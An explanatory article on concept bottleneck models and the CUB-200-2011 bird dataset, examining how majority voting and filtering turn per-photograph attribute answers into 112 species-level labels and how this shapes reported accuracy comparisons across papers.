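# Class-level attribute labels in the CUB birds benchmark and the apparent accuracy of concept bottleneck models

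## What is a concept bottleneck model, and what does the CUB birds dataset record?

A concept bottleneck model is an image classifier that works in two stages. It first predicts a list of attributes that people have names for, such as whether a bird's wing is black, and then predicts the label, here the bird's species, from that list. The attributes are the "concepts", and the list is the "bottleneck" because the second stage receives no other information about the image. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues named the design and gave it its standard recipe in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), but researchers had already built face and animal recognisers on the same plan by 2009.

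Concept bottleneck models are appealing because a person can inspect the grounds of a prediction and correct them. For example, a radiologist who notices that the model has scored a smudge on an x-ray as a bone spur can overwrite that value and get a new diagnosis. The effect on accuracy matters because ordinary neural networks became more accurate than the early versions of these models, which left the impression that using readable concepts leads to more wrong answers.

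Much of the evidence on the size of that drawback comes from one collection of bird photographs, Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB). *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) calls it the standard visual benchmark for these models.

### From photograph to species

A function g turns the photograph x into k numbers, one per concept, and a second function f turns those numbers into a label, so the prediction is f(g(x)). In the usual CUB set-up, k is 112 and there are 200 possible labels.

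Suppose the photograph shows an American crow. Koh and colleagues crop it to its centre, resize it to 299 pixels and feed it to Inception-v3, an image network already trained on ImageNet, a large general collection of labelled pictures. For each concept, the network outputs a raw score, or logit, which can be any real number. The sigmoid function converts each logit into a probability between 0 and 1. For example, a logit of 3 for "wing colour is black" gives a probability of about 0.95, and a logit of −3 for "wing colour is white" gives about 0.05.

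The second stage, f, is much simpler. On CUB, it is a single linear layer that scores each species by multiplying the 112 concept values by that species' 112 weights and adding up the results. The model predicts the species with the highest score. The layer has 22,400 weights in all, and anyone can look up how much a black wing counts towards "American crow".

At this stage, the model no longer uses the image. If a fish crow in another photograph got the same 112 values, the model would have to predict the same species, however different the two images look. Many other networks predict attributes as a side task but predict the label directly from the image, so overwriting a predicted attribute doesn't change the label. In a bottleneck model it can, because f has no other input.

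The model's performance is measured in two ways. Task accuracy is the share of test photographs whose species the model gets right; random guessing among 200 species gets 0.5%. Concept accuracy is the share of photograph-concept pairs for which the predicted concept matches the label used for scoring. Each photograph contributes 112 pairs.

Concept accuracy can make a predictor look better than it is. Most concepts are absent from most birds (Koh and colleagues put the imbalance at about one to nine on average), so a predictor that always answered "absent" would still get a respectable score. To keep g from doing this, they gave the rarer "present" labels extra weight in training. They also took high concept accuracy as a sign that the model's scores match the real concepts, which is what makes corrections meaningful, but they conceded in a footnote that a model could score well through spurious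 correlations. The definition of concept accuracy also doesn't specify which labels to score predictions against, and CUB has more than one candidate.

### Three ways to train the two stages

Training requires photographs labeled with both a species and a list of concepts. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training on this data.

Independent training fits the concept predictor g and the label predictor f separately. It trains g to predict the annotated concepts from photographs, and f to predict species from the annotated concepts, which are coded as zeros and ones. At test time, f receives g's imperfect predictions instead of the annotations, although it was never trained on such predictions.

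Sequential training fits g in the same way, but then fits f on g's predictions instead of the annotations, so f can adapt to g's weaknesses. For instance, if g often confused grey wings with buff ones, f could give less weight to both.

Joint training fits the two together by driving down a single total:

total loss = species loss + λ × (sum of the 112 concept losses)

A loss is a number that grows as predictions get worse, and the weight λ (lambda) sets how much concept errors count relative to task errors. Joint training turns into sequential training as λ grows without limit, because the concepts take priority over everything else, and the concept labels stop mattering as λ shrinks to zero. For CUB, Koh and colleagues chose 0.01, the value with the best task accuracy among those that kept concept accuracy high on held-out images. Because the losses for 112 concepts are added together,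 this gives the average concept loss a weight of 1.12, close to the task loss's weight of 1.

Of the three training schemes, only joint training lets species errors reshape g. The score for "wing colour is black" can then shift towards whatever helps predict the species, as long as the gain outweighs the extra concept loss. Scores can also carry more information than whether a concept is present, because in the sequential and joint versions f receives raw logits rather than yes-or-no answers. A 3 and a 5 for the same concept both mean "present" but are different inputs to f.

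The control is a black-box model that Koh and colleagues call the standard model. It has the same architecture, including the 112-unit layer, but is trained only to minimise the species loss, without the concept labels. The layer's 112 values therefore need not correspond to anything a person could name. Since both models have the narrow layer, a gap in task accuracy between them comes from training the layer to match the concepts, not from its width.

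### What the dataset contains

Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011), in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, describe 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with about 60 photographs for most species. They took the species names from an online field guide, searched Flickr for each one, and had several workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, check every result. The species are hard to tell apart because some, including many sparrows, look nearly identical even to expert birdwatchers, and photographs of the same species can differ greatly, for example when one bird is flying and another is half hidden by a branch. The team's own classifier, built with 2011 methods, identified the correct species in 10.3% of uncropped photographs.

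The dataset comes with a suggested split, which TensorFlow's catalogue lists as 5,994 training images and 5,794 test images, or about 30 training images per species. It has no separate validation set, so Koh and colleagues held out a random 20% of the training images to choose settings such as the learning rate, then retrained on the full training set.

Nobody should expect a task accuracy of 100%. *The Ignorant Led by the Blind* (Branson, Van Horn and colleagues, 2014) mentions a small trial in which expert birders reached about 93%, without the song, behaviour and location they would have had in the field. Some of the species labels are also wrong. For *Building a bird recognition app and large scale dataset with citizen scientists* (Van Horn, Branson and colleagues, 2015), ornithologists checked the whole dataset and found 494 errors, a little over 4% of the images. About half of the mislabelled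 images show a bird from outside the 200 species.

Overlap with ImageNet also pushes scores up. Caltech warns on its dataset page that ImageNet contains some CUB photographs, so a network pretrained on ImageNet, like the one Koh and colleagues used, may already have been trained on part of the test set. These flaws presumably affect bottleneck and black-box models about equally, so they are a bigger concern for the absolute scores than for the gap between the two.

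Besides its species label, each photograph has a box around the bird, locations (keypoints) for 15 body parts such as the beak, belly and tail, and a set of attribute labels. Five Mechanical Turk workers clicked on each part in each image or reported that they couldn't see it. The dataset gives the median of their clicks and a visibility flag for each part.

The 312 attributes fall into 28 groups, each containing the possible answers to one question about the bird. The group for belly colour alone has 15: blue, brown, iridescent, purple, rufous, grey, yellow, olive, green, pink, orange, black, white, red and buff. *Source code for torch_concepts.data.datasets.cub*, from PyTorch Concepts, a software library for concept-based models, gives the complete list of names. Sixteen of the groups, with 239 of the 312 attributes, describe the colour of a part of the bird, from the crown to the legs.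 The rest cover patterns, the shape of the bill, tail and wings, the length of the bill, the bird's size, and its general build ("duck-like", "gull-like").

Wah and colleagues took these attributes from whatbird.com, a website that helps people identify birds, so the vocabulary was used to tell species apart before anyone built a concept bottleneck on it. The dataset's makers had a similar use in mind. In a companion paper, *Multiclass Recognition and Part Localization with Humans in the Loop*, Wah, Branson and colleagues built a system that asks a person questions such as "Is the bill black?" and combines the answers with computer vision to identify the species. The reasoning is that most people can't recognise a Myrtle warbler but can say what colour its throat is. Van Horn and colleagues later tested how well Mechanical Turk workers recognise birds. Even the pooled answers of ten workers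 per picture were wrong more than 30% of the time on a choice among 37 kinds of bird.

### One worker per photograph

For each image, five people clicked on the part locations, but a single Mechanical Turk worker answered the attribute questions and said how sure they were of each answer. Branson and colleagues show an example in which a worker, asked for the colour of a wing, ticks both black and white and marks the answer "definitely".

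The dataset stores such an answer as separate yes-or-no entries, one for each colour on offer. According to the readme file that comes with the images, reproduced in GitHub's *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, each line holds the image number, the attribute number, a 1 for present or a 0 for absent, a certainty score, and the seconds the worker spent. With 312 attributes for each of 11,788 images, the dataset has nearly 3.7 million entries.

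The certainty score runs from 1 to 4:

| Score | Worker's mark |
|---|---|
| 1 | not visible |
| 2 | guessing |
| 3 | probably |
| 4 | definitely |

On this scale, a 1 means that the relevant part of the bird was not visible, while scores of 2 to 4 grade the worker's confidence in something they could at least try to judge. A 0 for "leg colour is black" with a certainty of 4 is evidence that the legs are some other colour, but with a certainty of 1 it may only mean that long grass hid them. Anyone who uses the zeros and ones without the certainty column can't distinguish these cases.

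Wah and colleagues caution in their technical report that labels for attributes and part locations are more prone to error and subjectivity than species labels. Attribute questions also seem to have been harder to answer than part-location questions. In the companion paper, people took 7.6 seconds on average to answer an attribute question, with a wide spread, and 3.0 seconds to click on a body part.

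Some of the difficulty in labelling comes from the photographs. Branson and colleagues print examples with five answers to each question, colour-coded by certainty. For a picture of an ivory gull, the answers on crown and eye colour are unambiguous, but those on leg colour are highly uncertain. For a poor-quality picture of a whip-poor-will, many answers are marked "guessing". Five answers to a question show where people hesitate, but with one answer per image, the only sign of doubt is the certainty score, which is the worker's judgement of their own answer.

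The vocabulary also makes labels inconsistent, even when the picture is sharp and the worker is careful. Koh and colleagues give the example of a reddish-brown belly. The workers were not birdwatchers, and some called it red while others called it rufous, the birdwatcher's word for reddish-brown. Each colour has its own entry, so choosing rufous instead of red changes "belly colour is red" from 1 to 0 and "belly colour is rufous" from 0 to 1. Two photographs of the same species, with bellies of the same shade, can then differ on both concepts. The list has many other pairs of similar colours, such as buff and brown or olive and green, and repeats them for many body parts.

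Koh and colleagues said they replaced the individual answers with a majority vote within each species because of this noise. Most later work on concept bottlenecks has used their version of the labels.

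## How much accuracy did the bottleneck appear to cost on CUB?

On the majority-voted labels, Koh and colleagues' best concept bottleneck model got the species wrong in 19.9% of test photographs, compared with 17.5% for their black-box model. A loss of 2.4 percentage points looks small for a model whose reasons a person can read and correct. But the same paper also reports less favorable results, and later papers disagree about whether the bottleneck reduces accuracy at all.

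### The 2020 results

All the models in the comparison use Inception-v3, and the joint model's λ is 0.01.

| Model | Species error | Gap to black box (points) | Concept error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | +6.5 | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 24.3% | +6.8 | 3.4% |
| Joint | 19.9% | +2.4 | 3.1% |
| Black box | 17.5% | 0 | 9.3% (linear probe) |
| Black box without the 112-unit layer | 17.3% | −0.2 | – |
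| Multitask | 16.2% | −1.3 | – |

Random variation between training runs probably doesn't explain the joint model's gap. Two standard deviations was 0.6 points for the joint model and 0.8 for the black box.

Removing the black box's 112-unit layer made almost no difference, so the narrowness of the layer costs next to nothing.

The accuracy lost by tying the layer to named attributes depends on the training scheme. The independent and sequential models, whose concept predictors are trained without the species loss, score 6.5 to 6.8 points below the black box. On the 5,794 test images, they make roughly 375 to 395 more mistakes than the black box, an increase of nearly 40%. The joint model makes about 140 more, an increase of 14%.

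The joint model's concept error is no worse than that of the other two, but concept error doesn't measure the extra information that raw logits can carry, which could account for some of the model's extra accuracy. Koh and colleagues also trained a joint model whose linear layer takes probabilities instead of logits. Its species error was 22.4%, which doubles the gap to 4.9 points. They suspected that the sigmoid function makes the model harder to train. The sigmoid may also shrink useful differences between logits, since logits of 3 and 5 become probabilities of 0.95 and 0.99.

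The multitask model, which predicts the concepts only as a side task, was the most accurate. Its lead over the two black boxes suggests that training on the concept labels adds a little over a point of accuracy. The bottleneck models also trained on these labels, unlike the black boxes. The multitask model is therefore the better baseline for someone who already has the annotations and wants to know how much accuracy is lost by forcing predictions through the concepts. The joint model scores 3.7 points below it, and the other two bottleneck models score about 8 points below it.

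The concept errors made the trade-off look even better. The bottleneck models had a concept error of 3.1% to 3.4%, or about four of the 112 concepts wrong per photograph. To see whether a black-box model learns the same concepts without being trained on them, Koh and colleagues fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier for each concept, to its 112-unit layer. The probe got about ten concepts wrong per photograph. Its average F1 score, which rewards finding the "present" labels without raising false alarms, was 0.77, against 0.92 for the bottleneck models. They argued that anyone who wants readable concepts should therefore train for them from the start. However, all these concept errors were counted against the majority-voted label for the species, not against what a worker recorded for the particular photograph.

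### "Competitive", with "some trade-off"

In their abstract, Koh and colleagues called the bottleneck models' accuracy "competitive" with that of standard models. In the results, they wrote that they "do not observe a tradeoff" overall between high task accuracy and high concept accuracy. But in the caption to their plot of task error against concept error, they wrote that "On CUB, there is some trade-off". The black box and the joint models with a low enough λ had lower species error.

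The "overall" sentence covers both CUB and a set of knee x-rays, and the x-ray results support it better. The x-ray task was to grade arthritis on a four-level scale using ten concepts, such as bone spurs. The joint and sequential models had a root mean square error of 0.418 grades, against 0.441 for the black box, so the bottleneck improved accuracy. The sequential model needed only about a quarter of the data to match the black box. But the x-ray task differs from CUB in two ways that matter here: radiologists recorded the concepts separately for each x-ray, and they use those same concepts to decide the grade.

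Koh and colleagues acknowledged that the independent and sequential models were less accurate than the black box on CUB, and said that the joint model "closes most of the gap". It closes about two thirds of it. "Competitive" fairly describes the joint model, but their own numbers don't support "no trade-off" for CUB.

### Concept embeddings and the "complete" concept set

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) cited the 2020 paper for nearly the opposite point, that learning through concepts can hurt accuracy in practice. Their paper is titled *Concept Embedding Models: Beyond the Accuracy-Explainability Trade-Off*.

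Their concept embedding model (CEM) widens the channel between the concepts and the label. Instead of a single number per concept, the label predictor gets a vector, which on CUB has 16 numbers. For each concept, the network computes one vector for "present" (c⁺) and one for "absent" (c⁻), and uses the pair to estimate the probability p that the concept is present. It then passes on a blend of the two:

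concept vector = p × c⁺ + (1 − p) × c⁻

With 112 concepts, the label predictor receives 1,792 numbers. Both vectors depend on the image, so two photographs with identical concept probabilities can give the label predictor different inputs. Those inputs can therefore carry information about the bird that the concept names don't cover.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues expected this to help most when the concept set is incomplete, meaning that the concept labels lack some of the information needed to predict the task label. Their example was a set of celebrity faces in which eight attributes define the classes but the models get labels for only six. By contrast, they wrote that CUB's 112 concepts "form a complete description of their downstream task". That is reasonable for a table with one fixed list of attributes per species. The claim that the attributes visible in a given photograph are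 enough to identify the bird is much stronger, and their experiments, which use the majority-voted labels throughout, don't test it.

On CUB, with ResNet-34 as the image network, the black box reached a task accuracy of 73.4%, averaged over five runs. A plain joint bottleneck that passes on probabilities reached 73.0%, and one that rounds them to yes or no reached 67.1%. The CEM reached 77.1%, 3.7 points above the black box, and their 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. The CEM paper concluded that the CEM was the first concept-based model that doesn't have to compromise between accuracy, interpretability and the ability to respond to corrections.

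The CEM beat a fairly weak black box, which scored about nine points below the 82.5% that Koh and colleagues got from theirs. Even the CEM scored below the 80.1% of their joint model, though the image networks differ, so the scores aren't directly comparable. The CEM also had concept labels to learn from, which the black box didn't. The closest model to a multitask control is a hybrid that puts 1,680 unlabelled numbers next to the 112 concept scores. It averaged 70.7%, but its interval runs from 64.3% to 77.7%, which is too wide to tell us much about the effect of the labels.

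In a side experiment, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained a concept embedding model (CEM) on 28 of the 112 concepts, chosen at random, and it still reached 76.8% accuracy. If the model's accuracy depended mostly on the named concepts, removing three quarters of them should have lowered it more.

De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts*, count the CEM among the models that gain accuracy by leaking extra information from the image. Their alternative learns several formulas for predicting the label from the concepts and chooses among them for each input. They say it can match black-box accuracy "without compromising interpretability".

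### Class-level scores in 2026

*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) compares bottleneck models with a black box that uses the same image network, the small ResNet-18. The paper's proposed model, Res-SCBM, adds 20 unnamed values to the concepts and learns how all of them vary together. Its plain bottleneck model is "hard", meaning that it passes only zeros and ones to the label predictor.

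Two other papers from the same year report class-level scores without a black-box model for comparison. One is the audit by Saralajew and colleagues. The other is *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which ranks the concepts by how informative they are so that a user can work with only the first few.

| Source | Image network | Black box | Plain bottleneck models | Extended concept models |
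|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and colleagues | Inception-v3 | 82.5% | 75.7–80.1% | – |
| Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues | ResNet-34 | 73.4% | 67.1–73.0% | 77.1% (CEM) |
| Marcou and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 68.6% | 69.6% | 70.5% (CEM), 71.8% (Res-SCBM) |
| Saralajew and colleagues | ResNet-18 | – | 72.6% | 76.9% (CEM) |
| Chen and colleagues | Inception-v3 | – | 69.9–70.4% | 73.2% (Matryoshka) |

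In the three papers with a black box, a plain bottleneck loses less accuracy relative to the black box when the black box is weaker. The best plain model in each paper scores 2.4 points below a black box at 82.5%, 0.4 below one at 73.4%, and 1.0 above one at 68.6%. Three papers with different training recipes can't establish a trend, but one is plausible because concept labels are extra training material, and a weaker network may benefit more from them. If so, some recent results in which concepts don't reduce accuracy partly reflect weak baselines.

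*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) reports a far larger gap. Its black box reaches 91.9% on CUB, while its concept models range from 63.9% to 77.8%, so the best is 14 points behind. But this black box also beats the one from 2020 by more than nine points, and much of that lead presumably comes from a stronger network or training recipe. Attributing the whole 14 points to the bottleneck would therefore be a mistake.

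The scores also vary a lot between papers that train the same kind of model on the same image network. For a CEM on ResNet-18, Marcou and colleagues report 70.5% and Saralajew and colleagues report 76.9%. For a sequential bottleneck on Inception-v3, the 2020 paper reports 75.7% and Chen and colleagues report 69.9%. These differences of about six points are nearly as large as the biggest gap that Koh and colleagues found between a bottleneck model and their black box. Only comparisons within a paper give much evidence of how much accuracy a bottleneck loses, and even those depend on how well the baseline was set up. Saralajew and colleagues also warn against reading too much into differences in CUB accuracy because the annotations are so fuzzy.

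Marcou and colleagues also tested a smaller set of 22 concepts, drawn from seven of the 28 attribute groups, and the hard bottleneck's accuracy fell from 69.6% to 47.9%. The black box for that test, which had a narrower hidden layer, got 64.8%, so the bottleneck was now 17 points behind, though it had seemed to lose no accuracy with the full set. Using fewer concepts doesn't always lower accuracy this much. Chen and colleagues reached 70.3% with 24, but they had picked the most informative ones, and their label predictor takes raw logits as input instead of zeros and ones.

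Marcou and colleagues treat CUB with all 112 concepts as "concept-complete", as Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues did in 2022. Their evidence is that a linear classifier gets every species right from the true class-level labels alone.

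## How are 312 noisy attributes turned into 112 labels per species?

Koh and colleagues made their labels in two steps. Voting decides whether each species has an attribute, and filtering then drops the attributes that too few species have. These steps reduce nearly 3.7 million answers about individual photographs to 200 lists of 112 values, one per species, or 22,400 values in all. Every photograph of a species carries the same list.

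### The procedure

1. For each species s and attribute j, compute the share of photographs in which the worker marked the attribute as present:

   share(s, j) = "present" marks / ("present" marks + "absent" marks)

2. Turn the share into a single value, and copy that value to every photograph of the species:

   label(s, j) = 1 if share(s, j) > 1/2, otherwise 0

3. Count the species that have the attribute, and keep it only if there are at least ten:

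   keep j if label(1, j) + label(2, j) + … + label(200, j) ≥ 10

In Koh and colleagues' example, if more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, every crow gets the label "black wings".

That description leaves a few choices to the code. *Neuro-symbolic Rule Learning in Real-world Classification Tasks* (2023) reuses the procedure and gives pseudo-code for it. A tie counts as present, so the threshold is "at least half", not "more than half".

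The code also leaves an answer out of the vote if the worker marked the attribute absent with a certainty of 1 ("not visible"), so a worker who couldn't see the legs doesn't vote against black legs. All other answers count equally, whether the worker was guessing or certain. Koh and colleagues wrote that they didn't use the visibility information at training time, but the labels they trained on depend on it in this one way.

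The vote uses only the training photographs. The code then copies the results to the validation and test photographs, overwriting the labels workers gave them. *Neuro-symbolic Rule Learning* calls this "an odd decision", but acknowledges that it makes the labels consistent within each species and across all three sets. Copying also makes a model's concept accuracy on a test photograph depend on how workers described the training photographs of the same species.

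Each species' labels are decided by a vote over a small number of photographs. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues, 2022) lists 4,796 training photographs after setting aside a validation set, which is about 24 per species. If 40% of a species' birds have some trait, and the 24 photographs are a random sample, the trait has a 21% chance of reaching half the votes and becoming a label for the whole species, or 11% if ties count as absent. Labels for traits near the halfway mark therefore depend partly on which photographs ended up in the training set.

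### An invented species

A made-up species, the ditch finch, has 20 training photographs, 8 of males and 12 of females. Males have a black crown and a yellow breast. Females have a brown crown and a pale breast that some workers call buff and others white. Both sexes have dark legs, but grass hides them in 9 photographs.

| Attribute | Present | Absent | Absent, not visible | Share | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
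| Crown colour is black | 8 | 12 | 0 | 40% | 0 |
| Crown colour is brown | 12 | 8 | 0 | 60% | 1 |
| Breast colour is yellow | 8 | 12 | 0 | 40% | 0 |
| Breast colour is buff | 7 | 13 | 0 | 35% | 0 |
| Breast colour is white | 5 | 15 | 0 | 25% | 0 |
| Leg colour is black | 7 | 4 | 9 | 64% | 1 |

The labels omit the black crown, although it appears in 40% of the photographs. All eight males are labeled as having a brown crown, so a model that correctly predicts a black crown on one of them is marked wrong on two concepts, black crown and brown crown.

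No breast colour wins a majority, so the ditch finch ends up with no breast colour at all, although every worker saw one.

The visibility rule changes the label for black legs. The seven "present" marks are only 35% of all 20 votes, so without the rule the attribute would be labelled absent. The rule excludes the nine photographs in which the legs aren't visible, which raises the share to 64% of 11 votes, and all 20 photographs are then labelled as having black legs. This is a sensible way to find out the colour of a ditch finch's legs, but it describes those nine photographs poorly.

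Suppose that every ditch finch also has a pink bill, that all 20 workers marked it, and that eight other species have pink bills too. Voting gives the attribute to all nine species. Filtering keeps only attributes held by at least ten species, so it removes "bill colour is pink" from every list in the dataset.

Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, found a case where voting erased real variation within a species. Most photographs of black terns in CUB show black underparts, but some show white ones, probably because black terns lose much of their black plumage outside the breeding season. After voting, every black tern is labelled as having black underparts. Shin and colleagues found that these labels steer the model towards predicting black for the white-bellied birds too, and that it can get the species wrong if it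 correctly predicts white. They worried about the same problem in datasets about people. If most of the physicians in a dataset are white and race is one of the concepts, a model trained on voted labels might recognise an Asian physician only by first predicting that the person is white.

### Voting and filtering lose different things

Voting gives every photograph of a species the same labels, although the original 312 attributes could differ from one photograph to the next. The whole dataset therefore has at most 200 distinct lists of labels. Saralajew and colleagues cite differences between sexes and between plumages as examples of the variation this removes.

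Filtering doesn't change how similar the labels are within a species, which voting has already determined, but it removes attributes for all 200 species. It can remove the most informative ones. If a bird has a trait that only five species share, the trait rules out 195 of the 200 candidates, whereas a trait shared by half the species rules out only 100. But a rare trait is usually absent, and its absence rules out only five species. Averaged over 200 equally common species, a trait found in five of them provides about 0.17 bits of information about the species, compared with 1 bit for a trait found in 100. Dropping one rare attribute should therefore have little effect on average accuracy, but it may remove the best clue to the few species that have it.

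The two steps also interact. Koh and colleagues describe the dropped concepts as "too sparse", but they count species after the vote, not photographs. An attribute that workers marked in 30% of the photographs of every species would appear in more than 3,500 photographs, yet it would lose the vote in every species and be dropped just like an attribute nobody marked. Traits that only males have, or that workers describe with several different words, can be dropped for the same reason.

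### Which attributes survive

The source code of PyTorch Concepts lists the index numbers of the 112 surviving attributes. Matching them to the attribute names shows that each of the 28 attribute groups keeps at least one member. The survivors include 82 of the 239 colour attributes and 30 of the other 73.

| Group | Kept | Dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Wing colour | brown, grey, yellow, black, white, buff | blue, iridescent, purple, rufous, olive, green, pink, orange, red |
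| Crown colour | blue, brown, grey, yellow, black, white | the other nine, including red and buff |
| Leg colour | grey, black, buff | the other 12, including red, orange and yellow |
| Eye colour | black | the other 13 |
| Bill shape | dagger, hooked seabird, all-purpose, cone | curved, hooked, needle, spatulate, specialised |
| Head pattern | eyebrow, plain | the other nine, including crested, masked and capped |
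| Tail shape | notched | forked, rounded, fan-shaped, pointed, squared |
| Body shape | duck-like, perching-like | the other 12, including gull-like and hummingbird-like |
| Size | very small, small, medium | large, very large |

None of the 112 concepts describes any part of a bird as red, orange, green, olive, pink, purple, rufous or iridescent, and blue remains only for the forehead and crown. CUB has eight species whose names begin with "red-", such as the red-winged blackbird and the red-headed woodpecker, and the concepts can't express the red feature in any of those names. The cardinal's labels can include its cone-shaped bill, but not its red plumage or its crest. A person therefore can't tell the model that a bird is red by correcting a concept.

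Some of these losses result from the choice of species. CUB has only four hummingbirds, so "hummingbird-like" could hardly have reached ten species, even with careful labelling. For other attributes, the index list doesn't show whether few species have the trait or the workers' votes split. Rufous was probably lost to split votes, because many sparrows and wrens have reddish-brown patches that a worker could just as well call brown.

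Workers disagreed about whether reddish-brown bellies were red or rufous. The procedure deleted both "belly colour is red" and "belly colour is rufous" when it reduced the 312 attributes to 112.

Matching names to index numbers is also easy to get wrong. The list counts from 0, as Python does, but CUB's own files number the attributes from 1. Reading the list as if it started at 1 would shift every name by one place, and the surviving wing colours would be blue, rufous, grey, orange, black and red. That can't be right for a dataset with 21 species of sparrow, because no species would have brown wings. Yet Chen and colleagues' ranking of the 112 concepts includes orange wings, orange upperparts and a spatulate bill, which fit the list only if it starts at 1.

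The attribute names have probably shifted by one place, so that "orange wings" is really "black wings". This wouldn't affect accuracy, because the model trains on columns of zeros and ones, not the names, but it would mislead anyone reading the model's explanations, which are the reason for using concepts.

### The case for doing it

Koh and colleagues used majority voting to reduce noise, which works very well against random mistakes. Suppose that all the birds of a species look alike and that each worker independently gives the right answer 80% of the time. A single answer is then wrong one time in five, but a majority of 24 answers is wrong only about one time in a thousand. It's hard to think of a better simple method for finding out what a species generally looks like.

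The calculation fails when birds of the same species differ or when the workers' mistakes have a common cause. If a species has two plumages, the 24 answers describe birds that look different, and the minority may all be right. If most workers call a rufous belly brown, adding more votes makes the wrong label more likely to win.

Koh and colleagues acknowledged part of this. They called the assumption that all birds of a species share the same attributes an approximation, and said it was "mostly true for this dataset", with exceptions for hidden body parts and for differences between sexes and ages. They didn't quantify "mostly" there, but Saralajew and colleagues later found that the voted labels match the workers' answers on about 82% of photograph-concept pairs.

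The team explains the filtering more fully for their knee x-ray dataset, where some of the 18 clinical concepts were absent from almost every x-ray. They found that these concepts had too few positive examples to predict accurately, and that including them also made the predicted arthritis grades less accurate. They dropped every concept that was absent from at least 95% of the training data, leaving ten concepts. The CUB threshold is nearly the same, since ten species out of 200 is 5%. Shin and colleagues give the same reason for filtering CUB, that concepts with so few positive examples are hard to predict.

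The argument is weaker for birds. An attribute that just misses the cut belongs to nine species, so it has over 200 positive training photographs, whereas the same network has to learn each species from about 24. Dropping rare attributes may still improve accuracy on CUB, but a shortage of examples isn't an obvious explanation, at least for attributes near the threshold.

### How the processed labels spread

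Most researchers who use these labels never run the procedure. Koh and colleagues put their processed files online, and an earlier version of PyTorch Concepts included a note that downloading them was the simplest way to get the dataset. The current version automatically downloads copies from the code repository for concept embedding models. The files still contain folder paths from the computer cluster where the 2020 team made them, so the loader has a function that rewrites those paths for the user's machine.

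Descriptions of the dataset often mention the filtering but leave out the voting. The PyTorch Concepts documentation page *torch_concepts.data.CUBDataset* describes the photographs as annotated with 112 attributes that Koh and colleagues selected from the full 312. Marcou and colleagues say CUB has 312 concepts per image, of which they keep 112. Chauhan and colleagues describe "human-labeled concept attributes" in 28 categories that result in 112 binary labels. These descriptions are accurate but incomplete, and a reader could easily assume that a person had looked at each photograph and given those 112 answers.

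The two kinds of label can mix in code. The earlier PyTorch Concepts loader has an optional setting, off by default, that randomises labels according to how certain the worker was. It takes the certainty score from the worker's answer about the photograph but the label from the processed file. If a worker was certain that a male ditch finch did not have a brown crown, the code would attach that certainty to the voted label, which records a brown crown.

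Shin and colleagues also used the voting, citing several earlier papers that had done the same, and reported that it greatly improves task performance. They criticised it for ignoring minorities, and left the trade-off between performance and fairness to future work.

Researchers have also used the labels on other datasets. One is Waterbirds, which pastes CUB birds onto land and water backgrounds to test whether a model relies on the background. *Constructing Concept-based Models to Mitigate Spurious Correlations with Minimal Human Effort* (Kim, Wang and Qiu, 2024) used the 112 labels on Waterbirds as the standard for judging LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. LLaVA found 92% of the concepts labelled as present, but only 21% of its "yes" answers matched a label.

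Kim and colleagues concluded that LLaVA outputs "yes" too often, which probably explains most of the false alarms. They also warned that the labels might not be fully accurate after the processing. If LLaVA detected white underparts on a black tern, the scoring would count that as a mistake.

A related problem for people is that a photograph may hide the body part a label describes. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) describes a study in which participants saw a model's concept predictions for two similar birds, Le Conte's sparrow and the Savannah sparrow. From the 112 concepts, the researchers chose six whose labels differ between the two species. They then had to discard test photographs in which a branch or the bird's pose hid the relevant body parts, because participants couldn't have checked the predictions against the picture.

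## How often do the species labels disagree with the pictures?

The class-level labels disagree with what workers recorded for individual photographs on about 18% of photograph-concept pairs, or about 20 concepts per photograph. Saralajew and colleagues compared the two sets of labels on the same 112 concepts and found that they matched on about 82% of pairs.

Doubtful answers explain little of the gap. When Saralajew and colleagues kept only the answers marked "definitely", agreement rose to about 84%, while coverage, the share of pairs still in the comparison, fell to about 55%. The dropped answers must therefore have matched the class-level labels about 80% of the time, nearly as often as the confident ones. They conclude that the mismatch is structural, not a product of low-confidence labels. But confident answers can still be wrong, since a worker who calls a rufous belly red has no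 reason to mark the answer "guessing".

### Hidden parts, lost variation and mistakes

Saralajew and colleagues name three sources of disagreement. One is that photographs hide parts of the bird. In one of their examples the legs aren't visible, but the class-level labels still include the species' usual leg colour.

Disagreements also arise because voting removes variation within a species. A worker who marks white underparts for a black tern with a white belly is right, but the class-level labels for that species have "white" as absent and "black" as present, so one correct description produces two disagreements.

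The workers also make mistakes. Another example photograph shows only a bird's head, yet the worker recorded concepts for its body and tail.

The direction of the disagreements gives some idea of how much each source matters. In 64–65% of them, or about 13 concepts per photograph, the worker marked the concept as present but the class-level label has it as absent. The reverse happens for about seven concepts per photograph.

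Hidden parts should mostly produce the rarer kind of disagreement, where a concept is present in the class-level labels but absent from the worker's. This happens, for example, when a worker can't see the legs and marks no leg colour. Hidden parts can produce the more common kind only if the worker guesses at something out of view. Unless such guesses are very common, hidden parts account for at most about 35% of the disagreements, and probably less, because unusual plumages and naming mistakes also contribute to that 35%.

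The "definitely" filter also suggests that hidden parts are not the main cause of the disagreements. It removes every answer marked "not visible", yet agreement rose by only two points and the direction of the disagreements hardly changed.

Saralajew and colleagues nonetheless call visibility a primary driver of annotation noise in their appendix, because agreement is lowest for the groups of concepts that photographs most often hide, such as details of the tail, and higher for overall colour. But those details are also hard to judge when they are visible. The two wing shapes among the 112 concepts are "rounded" and "pointed", and two careful people could easily disagree about which describes a perched bird's folded wing.

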